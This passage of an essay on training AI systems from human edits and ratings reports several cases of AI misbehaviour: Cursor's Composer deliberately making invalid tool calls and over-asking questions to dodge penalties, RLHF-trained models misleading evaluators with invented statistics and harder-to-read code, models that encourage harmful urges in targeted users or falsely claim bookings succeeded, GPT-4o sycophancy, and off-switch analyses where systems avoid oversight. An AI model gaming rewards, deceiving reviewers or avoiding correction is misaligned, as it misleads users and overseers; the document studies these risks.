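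Acceptance also depends on much more than the suggestion. In a smaller study of 21 programmers, Mozannar and colleagues correctly predicted acceptance 62% of the time from the usual records, and 84% of the time when they also knew what the programmer was doing at that moment, such as thinking or reading documentation.

### Four ways to get fewer edits

Suppose an assistant writes a company's monthly reports, which contain 1,000 claims, and 40 of the claims are wrong. Editors correct 32 of these and change another 48 claims as a matter of taste, which makes 80 edits. A new version of the assistant gets only 60 edits. Any of these changes could explain the drop:

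| | Claims written | Wrong claims | Wrong claims corrected | Correct claims changed | Total edits | Wrong claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1,000 | 40 | 32 | 48 | 80 | 8 |
| Makes fewer errors | 1,000 | 15 | 12 | 48 | 60 | 3 |
| Matches the editors' habits | 1,000 | 40 | 32 | 28 | 60 | 8 |
| Makes errors that are harder to notice | 1,000 | 40 | 12 | 48 | 60 | 28 |
| Writes less | 750 | 30 | 24 | 36 | 60 | 6 |

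Training that penalizes the total amount of editing rewards all four equally, although the number of errors that reach readers ranges from 3 to 28. To tell them apart, the company needs observations that the edit count doesn't provide:

- If the assistant makes fewer errors, a check of its claims against the company's accounts will show it. The share of wrong claims falls from 4% to 1.5% in that row and stays at 4% in the others.
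- If it has learned the editors' habits, the improvement will shrink or vanish when other people edit drafts from both versions.
- If its errors have become harder to notice, an expert who checks the unedited claims will find more wrong ones than before. Planting errors in the drafts may not reveal this, because the planted errors could be easier to spot than the assistant's own.
- If it writes less, the reports will contain fewer claims. The company can measure this from the drafts it already has.

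A real system may do several of these things at once.

### Larger boxes at Alibaba

Preempting edits can be sensible. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where software designed to minimize wasted space tells workers which box to use for an order and how to pack it. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by taking a larger box, and these departures slowed them down.

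According to the study, workers sometimes deviated from the software's instructions because they had information the software lacked and a better solution. In other cases, the instruction was too complicated, and they couldn't or didn't want to follow it exactly. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) gives the example of an order with many items or unusual shapes.

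Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages would lead workers to switch to a larger box. A new packing algorithm then prescribed a larger box for those packages from the start. To test it, the researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages the model picked out, the new algorithm cut the rate of switching to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

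Those are the published rates. Another summary of the study, listed under Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), gives 30.1% and 24.5%, almost the same reduction. According to that summary, the trial covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018.

The time saved seems too large to come only from avoided switches. For every 100 of these packages, workers made about 6 fewer switches but saved the time it takes to pack 4.5 orders. Larger boxes must also have been quicker to fill for workers who would have followed the old instruction, unless each switch wastes most of the time needed to pack an order.

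There were many such workers. Even under the old algorithm, they didn't switch to a larger box for about 70% of the packages the model picked out, so the new algorithm probably used more cardboard than necessary. Miller reports that Alibaba may spend more on boxes, but that shorter delays would more than make up for it and that the change could save the company over $2.6 million a year.

This case is benign mainly because the software is supposed to account for the workers' difficulties. A tight box that takes a long time to pack is a worse choice than a roomier one, even if it looks better before packing time is counted. A planner's dislike of a low forecast, by contrast, doesn't affect how many units customers will buy. The researchers also measured packing time, so they would have noticed if workers had followed the new instructions more often but packed no faster.

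The same approach would do harm in the bail court that Angelova and colleagues studied, because an algorithm that changed its recommendations to avoid the judges' overrides would mostly adopt the judges' mistakes.

### Treating a human takeover as a penalty

People who supervise robots can correct them by taking over the controls. DAgger, a common family of training methods, trains the robot to imitate what the person does next. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong et al., 2023) instead penalises the takeover itself, giving the robot's last action before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other action 0. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to act in ways that lead to as few takeovers as possible.

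The reason to penalize human interventions instead of imitating them is that people often notice a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, imitation teaches the car to slam on the brakes, while penalizing the takeover teaches it to avoid getting into that position.

Luo and colleagues tested the method in simulation with "experts" who were bad at the task. A score of 100 is the level of a very good controller, and HG-DAgger is a version of DAgger in which the expert decides when to take over:

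| Task | Expert's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

The robots became far better than the experts who supervised them. Random takeovers generally gave much worse results, though the hopping score varied widely between runs. The method also worked with a real person and a real robot arm. After about 20 minutes, the arm had learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth 95% of the time.

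The simulated experts were clumsy, but they were good judges. They usually took over when their own action would have been better than the robot's by more than a margin δ, and a separate and often much more accurate scoring function decided which action was better. The theory reflects this. Let *V*\* be the best possible long-run performance, *V*ₛ the expert's own performance and *V*ⱼ the performance of a robot that always followed the scoring function. Under the paper's assumptions, the trained robot falls short of the best by at most

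$$\min\{V^{*}-V_j,\;V^{*}-V_s\}+\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here ε is how often the robot's actions differ from the expert's or the scoring function's, and γ is how much weight the calculation gives to the future. The comparable limit for DAgger contains only *V*\* − *V*ₛ, so it depends on how well the expert performs the task. With RLIF, an expert who performs the task poorly can make up for it by judging the robot's actions well. The last term reflects how the expert's tolerance hurts performance, because an expert who tolerates larger mistakes (a larger δ) gives the robot less reason to correct them.

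This suggests that edit-cost training should work well for editors who can tell when an output is wrong, even if they correct it poorly. It should work badly for the planner who changes a correct forecast of 100 to 110, because that planner intervenes when the system is right. When Luo and colleagues gave their simulated experts worse judgment, the trained robots also performed worse.

The supervisor also has to intervene when the robot does nothing. If people took over only to prevent damage, a robot could avoid every penalty by standing still. Luo and colleagues' simulated experts would normally take over from a motionless robot too, because moving the pen would be better than leaving it where it is.

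### Suggesting less code

Autocomplete tools for programmers have a similar problem, because nobody can reject a suggestion that never appears. Sometimes showing nothing is right. For example, even an excellent model can't know what a programmer will type in an empty file they have just opened.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, built this into the reward for Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

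$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to stay silent below that.

The training method tries out suggestions on users and makes the model more likely to produce ones like those that succeed. It needs data from the current version of the model, because the calculation assumes that the version being trained made the suggestions. Cursor therefore released new versions throughout the day and needed 1.5 to 2 hours to collect the data for each step.

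The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, while users were interrupted less. That is an improvement, but the figures don't show whether the accepted suggestions were as long or as useful as before.

Length matters because the start of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole of it. To demonstrate this, Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 short programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and checked which piece their model rated most likely to be accepted by programmers. When the prompt already included at least one line of the solution, the top-rated piece ended within the first fifth of the code for over 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. Every piece was correct as far as it went, so a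 system that picked suggestions this way would be accurate but nearly useless. Some of the bias toward short pieces may have arisen because the model learned from Copilot's suggestions, which were short.

A better threshold would depend on how much time a suggestion saves. Mozannar and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, a tool should hide a suggestion if its chance of acceptance is below

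$$\frac{\text{time to check it}+\text{waiting time}}{\text{time to write the code after a rejection}-\text{time to edit the suggestion after accepting it}}$$

Suppose the user never has to wait for a suggestion. A suggestion that takes 5 seconds to check and would save 20 seconds of work is worth showing if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. One that takes 1 second to check and would save 2 seconds needs a chance above 50%. A fixed 25% threshold would let through too many short suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say that Tab's actual reward takes the size of a suggestion into account, though they don't give the formula.

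According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimized Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the code. An early version trained with reinforcement learning instead produced long suggestions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

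Cognition, which makes the competing editor Windsurf, held the number of predictions roughly constant while improving its model, so that the model couldn't raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. But there may be no single right amount of code to suggest. *Windsurf Tab v2* reports that some users found a model too aggressive while others found the same model too timid. Cognition let users choose how aggressive the suggestions were, which seems better than training one model on everyone's rejections and giving them all the average.

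Another option is to stop using live reactions as the reward. For a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, GitHub had a large language model grade the suggestions against written criteria. Its staff regularly update the criteria after reviewing the results. This removes the direct reward for pleasing whoever is typing, but the model being trained can still learn to exploit mistakes in the grading.

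### Two ways Composer avoided penalties

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and makes changes across a whole project. Cursor trains it on users' responses in the five-hour cycle described earlier. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor runs each new version through a set of coding tests and releases it only if the results haven't become significantly worse.

Besides the small rise in lasting edits mentioned earlier, the improved Composer 1.5 received 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and responded 10.3% faster. The speed gain is clear. The other two changes probably reflect better code, but they would also appear if Composer made mistakes that users were slower to notice.

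Two failures came from gaps in the reward. One involved tool calls, the instructions Composer sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out any training example with an invalid tool call, presumably because the call looked like a technical fault. Composer learned to make invalid tool calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail.

This could happen without any planning by the model. On a hard task, most of what Composer tries fails, and training makes those attempts less likely. When broken calls are left out of the training data, nothing makes them less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so broken calls gain probability as genuine attempts lose it. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

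In the other failure, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user throws it away, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking a question scores higher.

With a reward this simple, Composer would still make any edit that was more likely than not to succeed. The real reward kept favouring questions, however rarely the model edited, until Cursor changed it. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to a "quirk" in the reward, which they don't explain.

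Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing. This works as intended because a Tab user hasn't asked for anything and loses little when Tab suggests nothing. A Composer user, however, has asked for a piece of work and doesn't have it yet. Still, banning or penalizing every question would be a mistake, because some requests are ambiguous and guessing would waste more of the user's time than asking.

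Cursor seems to have concluded that one reward isn't enough. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model trained mainly on simulated coding sessions. The reward included separate terms for coding style, communication and careless use of tools, such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. The model still developed new problems, such as writing long chains of reasoning into code comments or no longer using any tool except the command line, and Cursor added further rewards when it noticed them.

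Cursor also tests separately how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it leaves code alone when a user only asks a question. A model that never edited anything could do well on the second test, but it would fail Cursor's main benchmark, where the median task requires changing 181 lines.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues admit that a model has more opportunities to exploit a live system, but argue that it is less likely to get away with it. Cheating on a benchmark just raises the model's score, whereas real users will notice because they are trying to finish their work. Each attempt to cheat therefore shows developers a problem to fix.

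Much of this is true. Composer's users are mostly people who can run the code, and they usually respond within an hour. Someone who asks for a new button and gets three questions in a row will be annoyed, and a benchmark without a simulated user can't measure that annoyance. Users also bring problems that no test designer has thought of.

But both failures raised the model's reward despite annoying users. Cursor found the problem with clarifying questions by watching the share of responses with edits, which wasn't part of the reward. Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". That is true by definition, and both failures happened because the reward didn't capture what users wanted.

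The argument is weakest when the user can't see the fault. For example, Composer might add a page to a website without the check that stops strangers from opening it. The page works for the user, who keeps the code, so the model is rewarded. A benchmark with a hidden test for that check would catch the mistake every time.

It is also weak when the mistake affects someone other than the user. Code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for the person who requested it but a lot for the colleague who has to change it next year. Some users also want the wrong thing, such as a planner who likes high forecasts and so won't report one as a bug.

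Frequent releases make delayed faults harder to use in training. If a bug appears a month after the user accepted the code, Cursor could have released more than 140 newer versions by then. The bug report would describe a model that nobody uses any more, and this kind of training works best with data from the current model. Cursor could still turn the bug into a permanent test for future versions.

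Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer without supervision, with users returning only every few hours. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. That is plausible for faults that stop a program from working. But feedback on less obvious faults could become less clear, because a user who returns to several hours of changes will probably try the program before reading all the code, and may never read it.

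## The alignment risk of learning to satisfy the editor

AI safety researchers call a system aligned if it tries to do what the people responsible for it actually want. Training on edits seems a natural way to get there, because people edit outputs to get what they want. But a system that becomes good at producing what editors accept may also produce things they would reject if they knew more. The argument for worrying about this has four premises:

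1. Editors make systematic errors, so someone who knew them well could predict many of their mistakes.
2. A capable model can represent both what is true and what an editor will accept.
3. Where the two differ, training on edits favours what the editor will accept.
4. They differ most where outputs are hardest to check.

### Two models that give the same answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the security camera will show after each plan it might carry out. Some plans keep the diamond safe, and others let a thief take it while a tampered camera still shows a diamond. To predict the picture correctly, the AI has to account for the tampering, so it has the information its owners need. They therefore train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still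 in the room, using cases where people are sure of the answer.

Two kinds of model would do equally well in this training:

- A **direct translator** takes what the AI has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree until somebody fools the camera. Then the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

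For a forecasting system, direct translation means forecasting the sales it expects, and human simulation means forecasting what the planner would enter. Christiano and colleagues point out that if people ever make a mistake in the training answers, the human simulator does better in training because it copies the mistake. For most of their analysis they assume perfect answers, so the two models do equally well. An edit log is a harder case because it contains many mistakes.

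"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects any training scheme that fails in even one plausible situation. It therefore shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

Current models can represent a good deal about editors. CIPHER, for example, produced usable descriptions of what a simulated user liked. It is less clear that a model which reproduces an editor's mistake also represents the right answer. The model can do harm either way, because it can learn a convincing style without representing that its claims are wrong. Whether it represents the right answer matters more for the remedy. If it does, better training might bring the answer out, and if it doesn't, somebody has to supply it.

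### Are the mistakes too rare or too random?

Suppose a log has 10,000 cases and the editor got 200 of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, a human simulator can't predict them and gains nothing over a direct translator. If the mistakes all concern holiday promotions, the simulator can learn to copy them, and it will fit the log better than the translator in all 200 cases.

Christiano and colleagues think a very small number of errors may be tolerable if training already leans toward the truthful model. If 10,000 examples were enough to train a truthful model, they would accept an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They also discuss collecting a billion examples without any errors, which they think might be achievable with enough care.

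Edit logs fall far short of this. At the three manufacturers in the supply-chain study, about a third of upward adjustments were in the wrong direction. Upward adjustments were also too large on average, a regular error that a model can copy.

Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only if a person is confident that an alternative is better. This would stop a model from learning many matters of taste, but it wouldn't help when a planner is confident and wrong. They also suggest finding and rechecking the few training cases that have an unusually large influence on the model. That could work for rare mistakes, but not for a planner who adds 10% every week, because that habit doesn't produce any unusual cases.

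Collecting edits from many people can also cancel out individual errors, but not the errors that most of them share. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* accepts that having many judges might help somewhat, because a model that is unsure who will judge its work has less opportunity to exploit that person's weaknesses. But a capable model may be able to guess from context what kind of person it is dealing with, and some weaknesses, such as a liking for flattery, are nearly universal. In edit logs, averaging will remove the effect of one translator's favourite synonym but not of a tendency that most planners share, such as raising forecasts too far.

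Better-informed reviewers would also help, up to a point. Cold Takes imagines the Catholic Church training an AI in the 1400s, with its best scholars judging the answers. The AI would learn to avoid errors those scholars could detect, but it would still score best by repeating the errors they all shared.

### Is the truth easier to learn?

Training could plausibly produce the direct translator by itself, because translating only requires a model to look up something it has already worked out, while simulating a person requires it to represent what that person believes and how they reason. Developers can strengthen any preference for the simpler solution by penalizing complexity or computing time.

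Christiano and colleagues respond by imagining a model whose picture of the world is far more detailed than a person's. If it represents a room as a vast number of atoms, finding the diamond among them could take a long and complicated calculation. Simulating a person gets no harder as the model's picture becomes more detailed, so at some point simulation is simpler. They are less sure that this defeats a penalty on computing time and leave that question open.

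Later proposals had similar problems. One would reward models whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a human simulator could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among answers that fit what a person would see.

A system trained on edit logs may fall between a pure translator and a pure simulator. For example, a forecasting system can estimate sales as well as possible and then add 10% to match the planner's edits, without simulating the planner's whole mind. This is barely more complicated than forecasting the truth, and it fits the log much better. Many systems trained on edits probably end up like this, accurate except where they reproduce their editors' predictable errors.

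### Will later events correct the drift?

Mistakes that an editor missed often show up later, when sales figures arrive, a program crashes or a patient comes back. If a system keeps inflating its sales forecasts by 10%, unsold stock will fill the warehouse and somebody should notice.

This protects the company only if somebody connects the full warehouse with the forecasts, and it changes the system only if the developer trains on the outcome, as hindsight feedback methods try to do. Outcomes are also scarcest where people most need them. A clumsy translation of a contract may never cause a dispute, and a court that detains someone never learns how that person would have behaved if released. Outputs that are hard to check when they appear are often, though not always, hard to check later.

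### Models that became more convincing without becoming more correct

The best experimental evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used two tasks where the right answer was known. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle.

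The researchers trained small models of about 7 billion parameters using ordinary RLHF. For the questions, they tried one reward based on people's judgments of similar arguments and another based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests.

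People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes per answer, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgments.

| | Questions, reward from similar judgments | Questions, reward from general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
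| Wrong outputs people accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| All judgments that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. In the first column, people judging the trained model did worse than chance.

Wen and colleagues found that people weren't misled through lack of effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When the researchers used actual correctness as the reward, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

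The trained models' errors had become harder to find. Wrong answers came with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, and could pass every test a student wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full test set, while the original model's passed 58%. The student caught the error in the original model's program with the first test but missed the errors in the trained model's program.

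The conditions made mistakes likely. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people could read properly in three minutes, and both models are old and weak by current standards. But tight time limits also occur in real work. The retailer's forecasters described earlier had about 22 seconds per forecast.

### Models that learned whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Another language model played the users. There were four kinds of conversation:

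| Conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user talks about an urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking went through |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The researchers partly built this in by designing simulated users who rewarded such behaviour. More surprisingly, when they made only 2% of the users in the first setting respond this way, the model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

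Two obvious remedies didn't solve the problem. Mixing in safety training data, even as three quarters of the total, didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, however, it stopped the lies but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination. Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they didn't run tests with real users.

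### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A milder case occurred with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

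The tests before release are more worrying. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is weaker evidence about what caused the behaviour than about the tests, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. The quick withdrawal also shows that people can notice such problems, at least when the behaviour is this obvious.

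### How far this applies to edits

Most of this evidence concerns ratings, and none of the three cases involved training on edits. An edit usually shows what would have been better, which a thumbs-down doesn't, so a model trained on edits should learn to fix visible errors faster than one trained on ratings. Many editors are also professionals who are responsible for the final text, unlike somebody rating a chatbot.

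These advantages disappear when the editor doesn't notice the error, because an empty edit then works like an approval. The share of wrong programs that Wen and colleagues' evaluators caught fell from about 70% to 52% after the model's training. If editors respond in the same way, a log from the trained model would contain fewer corrections for the same number of errors.

The training method probably matters more than whether people rate or edit the outputs. Training that penalizes the amount of editing is closest to these experiments, because the system tries different outputs and learns which ones people leave alone. Cursor's coding agent, which learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, is a real example of this kind of training going wrong. Preference learning gets no signal from an unedited draft, so it doesn't directly reward an error that nobody notices.

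A single round of training a model to imitate edits can reproduce the editors' mistakes, but it doesn't involve a search for new ways to please them. Repeated rounds are riskier. Williams and colleagues report similar results in preliminary experiments with a method that repeatedly trains a model on its own most successful outputs. Retraining on drafts that editors left unchanged is a weaker version of this method, since the log also contains corrections.

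Training on edits may also produce targeting, where a system behaves differently depending on who will review its output. Including an editor's identity in the context helps the system separate that person's taste from house style, but it could also let the system learn that one clinician checks every dose while another reads only the first paragraph. If the developer rewards the system for avoiding edits, that reward doesn't encourage it to be equally careful for both.

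### Edits as a means of control

When a planner stops a bad order, the edit also helps the company immediately, even if the system learns nothing from it. A system that could send orders without waiting for the planner would remove this safeguard, and researchers have asked when a system would have a reason to keep it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a choice among three options. The system is considering an action whose value to the person, *U*, may be negative. It can act at once, do nothing (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide. Its objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain about *U*.

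If the person knows *U* and chooses well, they approve the action only when *U* is positive. Deferring is then worth the average of max(*U*, 0). Without the person, the system can only act or not act on its best guess, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). The benefit of deferring is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

The benefit of deferring is never negative, because a well-informed veto can only remove bad actions. Suppose *U* is either +10 or −10, and the system assigns +10 a 60% probability. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2, so the benefit is 4. At 99%, deferring is worth 9.9 and acting 9.8, so the benefit is only 0.1.

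People also make mistakes. The last two columns assume that the person makes the wrong choice 5% of the time:

| System's confidence that the action is good | Acting alone | Deferring to a perfect judge | Benefit | Deferring to a judge who errs 5% of the time | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 0 |
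| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.4 | −0.4 |

In this example, the system should defer only if it is more likely than the person to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a system is sometimes right not to defer. They write that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch.

Nearly all the harm in the bottom row comes from the person rejecting good actions, which accounts for 0.495 of the 0.5 lost to their errors. Approving bad actions accounts for the other 0.005. An editor who keeps changing correct outputs gives the system a reason to avoid review, whereas the only reason to avoid a careless editor who accepts everything is the delay. Harmful habitual edits are therefore bad training data and also weaken the case for letting people make corrections.

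Training a forecasting system on actual sales would stop it from copying the planner's habits, but it would also teach the system how often the planner is wrong. At the retailer, half of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, so the system might reasonably learn that most of them aren't worth waiting for.

The system's confidence also has to be accurate. If it estimates that it is right 99% of the time but is right only 90% of the time, it will act alone and get 8.0 instead of 8.5. Training on an edit log encourages this overconfidence, because errors that nobody notices look like successes in the log.

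### When the system thinks it has learned enough

Each edit tells the system something about what people want, so the next one is less useful. A system that keeps learning may eventually conclude that people have nothing left to teach it, which researchers call the problem of "fully updated deference". This could cause trouble earlier, because a system that expects to know better later has a reason to avoid being switched off before then. *The Veto Variable* (2026), crediting the designers of the off-switch game, adds that a system that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

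One reply is that a system that has learned what people want should act on it. The table supports this only if the system is measuring the right thing. In that case, people are better off at 99% if the system doesn't wait. If it instead treats the planner's satisfaction as the goal, more edits will make it more confident about the wrong goal.

More edits of the same kind may not show why a planner made them. A system that learns only from edits can't tell an optimistic planner from a cautious one who is ordering stock, so it would have to act on some average of the two explanations. Asking the planner might show which explanation is right.

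Another reply is that complete certainty is a long way off, and a system that stays somewhat uncertain will keep deferring long enough for people to improve it. This is plausible as a temporary arrangement, but it depends on the system being well calibrated and on people staying more reliable than the system in the cases that matter.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why a system that is uncertain about what a person wants might still not defer to them. It may not value learning, for example because it gives extra weight to the worst case, including the chance that evidence will mislead it. Or it may not be confident that it can read the person's response correctly. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant puts the chance that its owner will like a hotel at 90%. Booking it outright has an expected value of 40 and asking first has 40.5, so even a small risk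 of mishearing the reply would make asking worse, and edits are much harder to interpret than a spoken "no".

A system may also have information that people lack. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist being switched off. For example, a forecasting system with access to delivery records may predict that a planner without access to them will reject a good order.

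### Valuing oversight for its own sake

If developers can't rely on uncertainty, they could train systems to accept correction even when the systems don't expect to learn from it. *The Veto Variable* credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with the idea that rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown could make this disposition stable. A system that wants to accept correction would presumably also help people find and fix flaws in that disposition.

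In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) formalizes corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction and shutdown. His system has five separate objectives: waiting for the person's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weight on waiting is so large that no gain on the other objectives can outweigh it. Nayebi proves that in a single round such a system always waits, even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. If the system learns the objectives slightly wrong, the chance of a failure stays small.

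The proof that the system waits isn't surprising, since waiting gets it more reward than any other action could. The table shows that when the system is 99% confident and the person errs 5% of the time, always waiting loses 0.4 per decision. It may be sensible to accept that loss while nobody can verify the 99%.

The proof can't supply an accurate measure of deference or truthfulness. Nayebi acknowledges that developers would still have to train these measures on good data. If they used people's approval to judge whether the system was truthful, the problem Wen and colleagues found could return. Waiting also doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi's proof that people benefit on average assumes, among other things, that the overseer stops every action that looks harmful given the information they have, and an overseer who no longer reads the drafts won't do that.

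One proposal gives a system the same reward for waiting for a person's decision whether the person then approves or rejects the action. Penalizing edits instead lowers the system's reward whenever somebody corrects it. A developer who wants the system both to accept correction and to do good work could reward it for submitting its work to review and score quality separately, using a measure other than the number of edits.

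## Ways to separate truth from habit in an edit log

A measure of quality that doesn't depend on the number of edits has to come from outside the log. Some companies already have one, such as sales figures, and only need to connect it to the edits. Others would have to run an experiment, ask their editors different questions, or pay people to do some of the work again. The tests for informative edits described earlier can show whether an editor knows something extra. The methods below are meant to use that knowledge without copying the editor's habits.

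### Learning from outcomes how much an edit is worth

Where outcomes arrive, a company can let planners adjust forecasts as usual and then correct the adjustments using past results. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, tested two ways of doing this. Integrative Judgment Learning uses the size of the adjustment:

$$\text{corrected forecast}=a_0+a_1\,y+a_2\,(y'-y)$$

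Human-Guided Learning uses only the fact that the planner made one:

$$\text{corrected forecast}=a_0+a_1\,y+a_2\,s$$

Here *s* is 1 if the planner adjusted the draft *y* and 0 otherwise. The system fits the weights *a* by regression on past sales and refits them as new sales figures arrive.

In the earlier promotion example, the planner raised a forecast from 100 to 140 and the product sold 110. After enough similar cases, the first method learns to use a quarter of each adjustment, and the second learns to add 10 units for an adjustment of any size. If the planner overreacts and adds 80 next time, the first method adds 20 and the second still adds 10.

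Brau and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with 353 people, who forecast steadily rising sales with occasional jumps. A message warned them before each jump. A second experiment had 95 people and much noisier sales. The researchers then applied both methods to nearly 4 million weekly forecasts from a large retailer that used machine learning. In the table, an error of 1 is about what someone would get by repeating the previous sales figure:

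| Average error | Laboratory | Noisier laboratory | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's draft | – | – | 1.02 |
| Person's adjusted forecast | 0.38 | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| Integrative Judgment Learning | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Human-Guided Learning | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The retailer's planners made the forecasts slightly worse, but the regression-corrected versions were better than the drafts. We would expect this if the planners' adjustments contained real information but were the wrong size. However, the regression also corrects the draft itself, through *a*₀ and *a*₁. The study didn't test that correction without the planners' input, so some of the gain may not come from their adjustments.

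Human-Guided Learning did worse in the noisier experiment, perhaps because it treated any adjustment as a signal. Someone who nudges a forecast by 2 units out of habit triggers the same correction as someone who knows about a special event. A separate button for special events would avoid this. At the retailer, planners chose one of ten reasons, such as weather or a discount, and each reason had its own correction.

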